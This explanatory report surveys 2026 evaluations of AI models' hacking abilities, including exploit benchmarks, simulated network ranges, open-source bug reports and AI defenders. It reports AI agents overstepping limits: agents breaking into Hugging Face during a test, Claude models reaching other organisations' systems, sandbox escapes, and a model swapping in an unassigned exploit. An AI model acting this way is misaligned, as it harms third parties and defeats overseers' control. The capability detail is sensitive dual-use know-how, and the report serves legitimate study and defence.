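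Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Several AI tools had already scanned curl, and its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than they were. Fort later wrote that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview had finished. These results show that Mythos Preview missed real flaws that another system could find, but not that the models are equally good in general.

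Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploitation would help with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it can do.

### Project Glasswing: 5,087 reports and 629 repairs

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

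| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. In April, Anthropic was sending the firms the most severe findings first, so the rest may contain a different share of false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers and warns that some of these may be false alarms.

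Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% on 22 May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 repairs out of 1,596 reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

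Repairs were scarce because people could not process the reports quickly enough. According to Anthropic's May update, as quoted by longform.social, maintainers described themselves as "severely capacity constrained", and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design repairs. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. VulnCheck found that fewer than 10% of Glasswing's findings had reached a maintainer after five months, and attributed the delay to the human work of checking and coordinating.

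So the small number of repairs is weak evidence against the findings, but it shows that finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. The count doesn't measure how many of the confirmed flaws an attacker could exploit.

### ExploitBench: what happens after the crash

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far agents could get in exploiting known flaws. It used 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and many other programs. The agent received a description of each flaw and the code change that fixed it, so it did not have to search for the flaw. V8's usual protections stayed on.

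The test measures 16 capabilities in five tiers. The agent must first reach the faulty code, then trigger the flaw. Next, it must gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage. It must then access memory outside the sandbox, and finally take control of the program and run its own code. Automatic checks with random values prevent an agent from passing a tier by claiming success.

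Each model had three attempts per flaw, with 300 turns in each. The table counts the flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage at least once, for five of the nine models:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Access inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
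| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Measured only by reaching a crash, GPT-5.5 did about three quarters as well as Mythos Preview. The two models differed more in the steps after the crash. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview usually gained its first access inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, but it needed 110 to 200 turns to finish.

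The other models' runs stalled at many different points rather than near turn 300, so the turn limit doesn't explain why they stopped. Changing the scaffold helped a little, as GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's Codex. Automatic reminders to keep working or to submit partial results had mixed effects, though *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 flaws when runs with and without reminders are combined.

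By September 2026 the test was too easy for the best model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI was concerned that the models had seen material about these flaws in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

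Memorised solutions may account for part of this drop, but the new flaws could also be harder to exploit. According to Epoch AI, the original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code. OpenAI selected the new ones for severity and recency, and some may not allow this. Scoring 39% on recent flaws is still strong evidence of skill, because few public exploits for them would have existed. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards on the public version of Astra, which refuses to write such exploits.

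### Is finding short and exploiting long?

In BountyBench, AI agents did far better at exploiting a flaw they knew about than at finding one, probably because many of the exploits took only a few steps. This result doesn't fit the simple explanation that AI learned to find flaws first because finding is a short task and exploiting is a long one. In V8, most of the agents failed even though they knew the flaw, because they had to get past several protections in turn.

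Finding flaws can also be a large job. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, but they were independent, so a failed run wasted only its own cost, about $20 on average. The stages of a V8 exploit depend on one another, much like the steps of an attack on a network. Whether a failure at one point stops everything after it therefore matters more than whether the task is labeled "finding" or "exploiting".

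The abilities to find and exploit flaws also overlap. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym, 157 through the flaw it had been given and 69 through a different one. While working on OpenAI's new set of V8 flaws, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

Even a difficult exploit targets only one program, and the agent can test each part on its own copy, restarting it after a crash. To break into a network, the agent must also choose among many machines. Mythos Preview could chain four flaws in a browser, but it completed The Last Ones, a network attack test, in at most six of ten runs.

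## Summer and autumn 2026: strong on bounded tasks, uneven on long ones

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as commercial models a few months older, but it fell well behind them on long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results from three sets of tests. Atomic Tasks covers bounded tasks, CyScenarioBench simulates whole attacks and lets the agent choose its route, and FrontierCyber requires the agent to find its own way into real systems.

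GLM-5.2 did best on the Atomic Tasks. It solved three that required several exploitation steps, low-level debugging and a new approach after the first one failed. Even on challenges it didn't solve, it sometimes ran its own code on the target or got into the internal network.

GLM-5.2 solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. It often finished exploring the network or completed an early exploit, but then failed to build on that progress in the remaining steps. Irregular judged its technical skill on bounded tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which did better on the scenarios. The company concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustaining a long attack rather than applying security techniques.

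But Irregular also found GLM-5.2 less reliable than the other three models. This could explain much of the gap, because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Irregular gives no side-by-side scores for the four models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap has other causes.

GLM-5.2 can also link steps when it has information about which flaws to attack. With that information, it completed 41% of the three-machine chains in RangeBench. Its difficulty with CyScenarioBench may therefore lie partly in choosing the next step.

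GLM-5.2 solved nothing on FrontierCyber either. Irregular doesn't report how the three older models did there, so this result isn't evidence of a gap between them and GLM-5.2.

### Four months behind on tasks, seven on a network

AISI found a similar pattern when it measured how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 self-contained tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs of The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run. It then matched each open-weight model with the older closed model whose results were most similar.

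| Open-weight model | Closest match on self-contained tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The matches stayed the same when AISI used its full suite and raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task, so a larger budget probably wouldn't reveal a wider gap on the bounded tasks.

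On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average.

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network, since it did worse there than a seven-month-old model that was not itself among the leaders in hacking.

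AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has many self-contained tasks but few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, which probably lowered their scores a little. Refusals hardly affected the results.

The lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An attacker who needs a whole attack chain would have to wait for open-weight models to catch up on networks as well as single tasks, so the longer lag matters more for that kind of attack. AISI points out that we can't infer from either figure how quickly open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

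The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. That would help if its runs failed by chance at different points, but not if they all stopped at a step the model couldn't do.

### GPT-6 Astra: 100% on bounded exploits, 59% on long scenarios

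OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for security work, on the same three sets of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a few of the counts.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Bounded: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
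| Bounded: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench: solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber: challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Sol had already scored near the maximum on two of the three kinds of bounded task. There are only 22 bounded tasks, so if they divide about evenly among the three kinds, the rise from 85% to 100% amounts to roughly one task.

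Astra improved far more on the long scenarios, solving more of them and solving them more consistently. It averaged 59% across all of them and about 66% on the nine it solved at least once. Sol averaged 27% across all of them and 45% on the six it solved at least once.

The number of scenarios solved at least once is less stable than the average. Astra solved at least three scenarios that Sol did not, but Irregular reports that OpenAI's models had already solved all but one of these in earlier runs. Sol's count of six may therefore partly reflect bad luck.

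Astra's perfect scores on bounded exploits didn't carry over to the long scenarios. If Sol succeeded at each step 85% of the time, a 27% success rate would correspond to a chain of about eight steps. By the same reasoning, Astra, with a 100% success rate at each step, should have completed every scenario. Either the scenarios contain steps harder than anything in the bounded tests, or Astra still has trouble connecting one step to the next.

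Evasion, or getting past defensive tools, may be a harder step. Astra averaged 100% on the other two kinds of bounded task, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. Some CyScenarioBench scenarios include monitoring that reacts to the agent. A single step with a 52% chance of success would limit an otherwise perfect agent to 52%, which isn't far from Astra's 59%. This explanation is only a guess, because Irregular doesn't report where Astra's failed runs stopped.

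The flat evasion score matters more than its small share of the table suggests. Most tests of long attacks have taken place on unmonitored networks, where an agent never needs to evade detection. On a monitored network, an attacker might need to do so repeatedly. At a 52% success rate per attempt, the chance of succeeding twice in a row would be 27%.

OpenAI's testing shows that Astra still fails at many bounded tasks when nobody knows the flaw in advance. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench because the best models had nearly exhausted them. In their place it now uses harder tests, including:

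- SRE-Bench, a public benchmark that asks agents to work out how a finished program operates without its source code. Its 262 program files come from 19 privately developed programs, so memorised answers are unlikely. With four attempts, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many tokens of output.
- Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's internal test, which has 22 challenges built on software similar to some that the company uses. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one.

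On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke four of the five runtimes (software that runs other programs) but only five of the 14 parsers, which read files in a particular format. All 22 challenges are bounded tasks solved by recovering a flag, as in an ordinary security puzzle, so Astra's results were uneven even on bounded tasks.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mythos is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

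Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores:

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | – |

According to a footnote, each company's CyScenarioBench scores come from different tasks, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's at long attacks. Its 15-percentage-point lead could be due to easier scenarios. For the same reason, Astra's 59% and Mythos 5.2's 76.3% can't be compared directly.

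The comparison between Anthropic's own models is more reliable. Mythos 5.2's failure rate was lower than Mythos 5.1's by more than a third on the long scenarios and by about half on CVE Rediscovery, which, judging by its name, tests whether models can find publicly recorded flaws again. Mythos 5.2 still failed almost a quarter of the time on the long scenarios.

Anthropic's other models also gained these abilities quickly. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all its security tests. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, then scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on both tests in the table when Anthropic ran it without safeguards.

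*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found the new model less prone to breaking out of its test environment. Anthropic's comparison includes no security score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it can't be used to rank that model's hacking ability.

### FrontierCyber: real systems and no planted flaw

Even a realistic simulated network has an attack route that somebody put there, which helps the agent. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test intended to remove that advantage by using real phones, routers, databases and hosted services, with their usual protections wherever the set-up allows. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look.

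Each challenge specifies the system to attack (the environment), the result that counts as success (the objective), and the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget (the configuration). The objective might be to read a protected file or reach a restricted part of a network. In one phone challenge, the agent controls an app with no special permissions and has to obtain a file from the Downloads folder. In another, the agent can reach the phone only by text message.

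Irregular hides a value that the agent can get only by reaching the objective, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, so finding a flaw useless to an attacker doesn't count as success.

The company also records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with an unusual name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed. If the name appears in the reasoning of a model attacking through the browser, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

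Some challenges use older versions of software with publicly known flaws, and the agent must turn one of those flaws into a working attack. The total of 86 solved challenges therefore isn't a count of zero-days.

#### Sol's 14%, 15% and 17%

Nobody knows the route in advance, so Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be. It considers factors such as how closely experts have already examined the software, how strong the protections are and how many flaws an attacker will probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty.

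| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard when it should have fallen, which casts doubt on the predictions. Astra did much better on the Easy challenges than on the others, so the Easy band seems meaningful. But it solved a larger share of Hard challenges than Medium ones. Without the number of challenges in each band, we can't tell whether this nine-point difference is more than chance.

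Irregular acknowledges that a single prediction can be wrong and advises reading results across the whole set. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Sol's flat results are averages over whole bands. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the bands.

The zeros on Elite are also weak evidence. A model with a 17% chance of solving each challenge, Sol's rate in the Hard band, would fail all seven about 27% of the time. With Astra's 39% chance, it would fail all seven 3% of the time. Astra's failures therefore suggest that the Elite challenges are harder, but Sol's are very little evidence of this.

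Irregular can't guarantee that every challenge has a solution, because it hasn't planted one. Some of the 140 challenges that Astra failed may have no solution that anyone could find with the same tools and budget, so a score of 38% could be close to the highest possible score or far below it. But Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, so impossible tasks can't explain most of Sol's failures in that band.

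FrontierCyber also goes out of date, because a new discovery becomes a known flaw once the vendor publishes it, and a repair can close the route altogether. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test and at about the same time. GLM-5.2's zero and Sol's 34 may not be comparable for this reason.

#### What Astra found

Irregular describes three of Astra's zero-days in general terms. One gave control of the server process in a widely used open-source database and affected several versions, including the latest. Another gave control of a browser process, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would need another flaw to escape. The third let a phone app that could read text messages also change or delete them without permission.

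OpenAI mentions a more serious case, in which someone without an account could read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. Successful runs across all three sets of tests cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming both models had the same price per token.

Irregular nevertheless observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It concluded that people could use Astra to cause real harm, because the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of systems.

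### A browser in 41 hours and a kernel in 12

OpenAI's security staff reported that Astra had successes against the kind of target that had resisted it in Irregular's tests. They tested it on a widely used browser and on the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They gave Astra the goal, the source code, working copies of both, common research tools and web access. It could run up to 64 subagents at once.

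The staff supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas, suggest where to look or steer it away from dead ends. Most people who search for flaws with AI do all three. Researchers also helped Mythos Preview in Anthropic's most serious browser attacks in April.

After 29 hours, Astra had found several zero-days in the browser and combined them into an exploit that ran its own code outside the sandbox. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. An automatic test can confirm that an exploit works even when the target has weaker defences than the testers believe.

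In the operating system, Astra found several zero-days and used one to build a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit gives more control to someone who already has access to the machine. In the museum, it would help an intruder who had reached the office computer but wouldn't get anyone onto the ticket server from outside.

These hours measure elapsed time, not the agents' total work. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout, the browser exploit would have taken about 2,600 agent-hours. OpenAI doesn't report the cost. It reports one success on each target but not the number of attempts, so the results show that Astra can succeed but not how often it does.

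OpenAI's successes seem to conflict with Irregular's finding about hardened targets. Gooding warns against treating the two companies' results as one set in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access. The two companies may also have used different budgets or meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's browser example needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox, while in OpenAI's trial, Astra found a complete route in at least one case.

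#### The Critical threshold

Largely because of such results, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI had said in August that it could no longer rule out this level, and it had rated Sol one level lower, at High.

A model qualifies for Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

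OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the decision in terms of the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. The browser and kernel trials are good evidence of this ability, although they covered only two targets. They are much weaker evidence that Astra can carry out a complete attack on an organisation. Each trial involved one piece of software in a laboratory, where Astra could study its own copy and try again after a failure. It didn't have to find the right machine among many or avoid a defender.

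Some of the vulnerability tests may also overstate Astra's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different, publicly known flaw from its training data to take control of the program. A real attacker could do the same against unpatched software, but the success doesn't show that Astra could exploit the assigned flaw.

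### Five steps through AISI's cloud

In a live organisation's network, mistakes that no test designer chose build up over years. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faults in the cloud platform where AISI's researchers work. They used a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but held no real data.

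The staff assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. The agent's goal was to gain higher privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. Like The Last Ones, the exercise tested what an attacker could do after the initial break-in.

They compared three methods:

- A coding agent reviewed the source code. It produced the most reports of serious flaws and also the most noise. Many of the flaws were less serious than the model thought, or some other part of the system already prevented their use.
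- An autonomous agent explored the staging platform itself and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see.
- A security researcher worked with a model, approving each action and following up the best leads by hand.

Both methods that used the running platform found the five-step route from an ordinary user's account to other people's data, which required no action from those people. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000, excluding staff time.

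The source-code review had seemed the least demanding approach because it was the easiest to set up, but it took the most human time, since only experienced engineers who knew the platform could sort the useful reports from the rest. On the running platform, an agent could test whether a suspected weakness could be exploited. For at least some of the steps, this gave it the same kind of immediate feedback that made crashes easy to find in software.

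This is better evidence about real attack chains than a success on a planted route, because AISI's engineers didn't know this route existed. However, it is only one route in one organisation's cloud. AISI doesn't report how often the models failed to find it, so £150 is the cost of a successful search, not the average cost of all searches.

During the exercise, AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An attacker using the same agent on the live platform would therefore have risked discovery. AISI doesn't say whether the alarms came early enough for someone to stop the attack.

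### An intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The intrusion is direct evidence that AI agents can get into a live company's systems, but an attack with this many agents doesn't show how often a single agent would succeed.

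OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and testing afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller cases from the company's own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

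These cases came to light because the agents got in. They can't show how often agents succeed, because nobody tested a known number of companies or counted the attempts that ordinary defences stopped.

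## December 2026: a hardened network compromised in every completed run

Testers can measure how often agents succeed on a simulated network because they can count every attempt. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

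Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong protections and no deliberately planted route.

### A research company's network

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

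The company keeps its accounts and permissions in three separate systems, one each for the corporate offices, network management, and research. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most powerful accounts. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity) runs automatically. In a museum organised like this, an intruder would be unlikely to find the password for an office computer on the ticket server, and that password would not open the archive.

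The agent starts on its own machine, with a connection to the network but no account on it. It must gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. To prove this, it must recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password as the flag. AISI gave the models only this objective, with no internet access.

### Five hours and five months

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
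|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so that run isn't evidence either way.

GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes despite its 12 successes. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. The best model of May 2026 completed The Last Ones, an easier range, in six of ten runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each run of The Last Ones.

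The two Astra models came out less than three months apart, and the newer one cut the median time by almost two thirds and the cost by about three fifths.

The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the test, so it was misleading for some coverage to suggest that AI had done in five hours what took people five months. A fair comparison would need a human team to attack the same network from the same starting position.

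The models solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results don't give a rate of progress.

AISI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures in this set-up don't establish the limit of its abilities.

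### Original and experimental security research

According to AISI, both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that this work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and the analysis of protocols, the rules machines use to exchange messages. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

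If nobody had left a staff password on the museum's ticket server, the intruder might notice that the archive responds differently to two similar requests, guess why, and design a third request to test the guess. If the guess was right, they might still have to write a program to exploit the flaw, because no existing tool would work.

Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that agents lacked security insight rather than the ability to carry out a plan. The Zero Energy runs are good evidence that the strongest models can now come up with useful ideas by themselves, in cryptography and other fields, and use them in a long attack. But they don't show which ability was missing in 2024, because an agent needs both to succeed here. Different runs may also have found the same route, so the 23 successes aren't necessarily 23 separate discoveries.

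GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weak evidence that ideas mattered. Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's bounded network attacks. If every step in Zero Energy were about that hard for it, Sol would complete a ten-step attack more than half the time. Instead it failed every attempt, which looks more like getting stuck on something it couldn't work out than making a small slip. But the two tests differ in many ways, and Sol may just have needed a larger budget.

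OpenAI rated both Astra models as Critical for cyber capability, and AISI says the Zero Energy results support that rating. The browser and kernel trials were weak evidence that Astra could carry out a complete attack on a hardened target, and Zero Energy is much more direct evidence.

This result can be consistent with Irregular's, which saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested attacks on individual products, such as phones and databases, with few weaknesses left for anyone to find. Zero Energy joins many products into a network, so an attacker can also look for weaknesses in how they work together. A model could be good at finding those weaknesses and still fail to find any in a single hardened product.

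Real-world attackers seldom seem to need original research. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none exploited new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many of these attackers use cheap open-weight models with ready-made agent software originally written for security testers. Several companies' models also reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, and most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Zero Energy therefore matters most to organisations that have already dealt with such weaknesses and expect their remaining protections to hold.

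### An accidental head start

The models started closer to their goal than AISI had intended. An error in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services from their own machine without first breaking into the network's outer machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the museum, the intruder could have reached the office computer without going through the ticket server.

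So the runs show what an attacker might achieve after the first break-in, which is also what The Last Ones tests. They don't show that the models could have broken in from outside. The error makes the task more realistic in one respect, because real networks also contain accidental mistakes, as AISI found when it searched its own cloud platform. But a different network may not have an equally useful mistake.

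AISI plans to test the two parts of the attack separately in the next version, starting some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside it. If agents succeed only from the inside, getting in is the hard part. AISI also plans to test other companies' leading models.

Several other features made Zero Energy easier than a real target, or at least different from one:

- A set of Windows protections that includes one for stored credentials was off, because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines.
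- The software lacked any updates released since the start of September, more than two months before the November tests.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. It also lacked the clutter that builds up over years.
- The objective was narrow. The models did not have to steal research, keep their access or cause any damage.

A larger network with real users and forgotten machines would give an attacker more ways in, but also more to search. In RangeBench, Kimi-K3's success rate fell when the researchers added machines unrelated to the attack. AISI notes that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, so its result is weaker evidence about companies that rely on cloud services.

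AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against misuse switched off, so the Zero Energy results show what the models can do when they don't refuse requests, not what an ordinary user could get from them. AISI's copy of GPT-6.2 Astra was a pre-release version. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access, according to Thesis9. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try repeatedly, although OpenAI also monitors accounts.

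AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or guidance from a person might improve the models' performance, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This is good reason to think the models can do more than the test required. But their success rate on a real hardened network could still be lower, because turning on the missing protections, installing the updates and repairing the router would each make the attack harder or make no difference.

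The most important omission is an active defender, which AISI had planned in April to include in future ranges. The models succeeded in Zero Energy despite its automatic endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. The test therefore can't show whether a defender would have noticed the models, or whether they could have continued once noticed.

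### Claude against Claude

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defenders could close connections, change passwords, stop suspicious programs and cut off machines.

In the first set of trials, the attacker had one hour to collect flags from a network of 6 machines or one of 30. These are the results with Opus 4.6 on both sides:

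| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on only one machine achieved little, because the attacker could use the same flaw on a neighbouring machine. A single defender controlling every machine stopped the attack completely and cost less than $3 per session.

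These zeros are mainly evidence that AI can close known weaknesses quickly. In the smaller network, the defenders took 3 to 15 minutes to put their first protections in place, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to take its first flag when there were no defenders. The defenders didn't have to recognise an intruder already at work.

In the larger network, the defenders also blocked all incoming connections, which made every server unreachable. This did not count against them, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured success by the flags the attacker took. The same defence would be impractical for a museum that needs its servers to sell tickets. The contests in CAIBench were stricter, since each team had to keep its own machine running.

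The researchers then used two more realistic exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains military and government security teams. Here the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had the administrators' passwords, a map of the network and access to the monitoring tools. In some sessions, a smaller model called alias2-mini replaced Opus 4.6 as the defender.

| Exercise | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
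|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

On the company network, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker but did not stop it from gaining full control. The defender changed all the passwords for the main network accounts but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found one of the new passwords in the records.

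The drop from 11 machines to six is weaker evidence than it looks. In another undefended session, the attacker also compromised only six machines because some workstations crashed. The increase in time is more convincing, since both undefended sessions lasted about four to five hours, but it comes from a single defended run.

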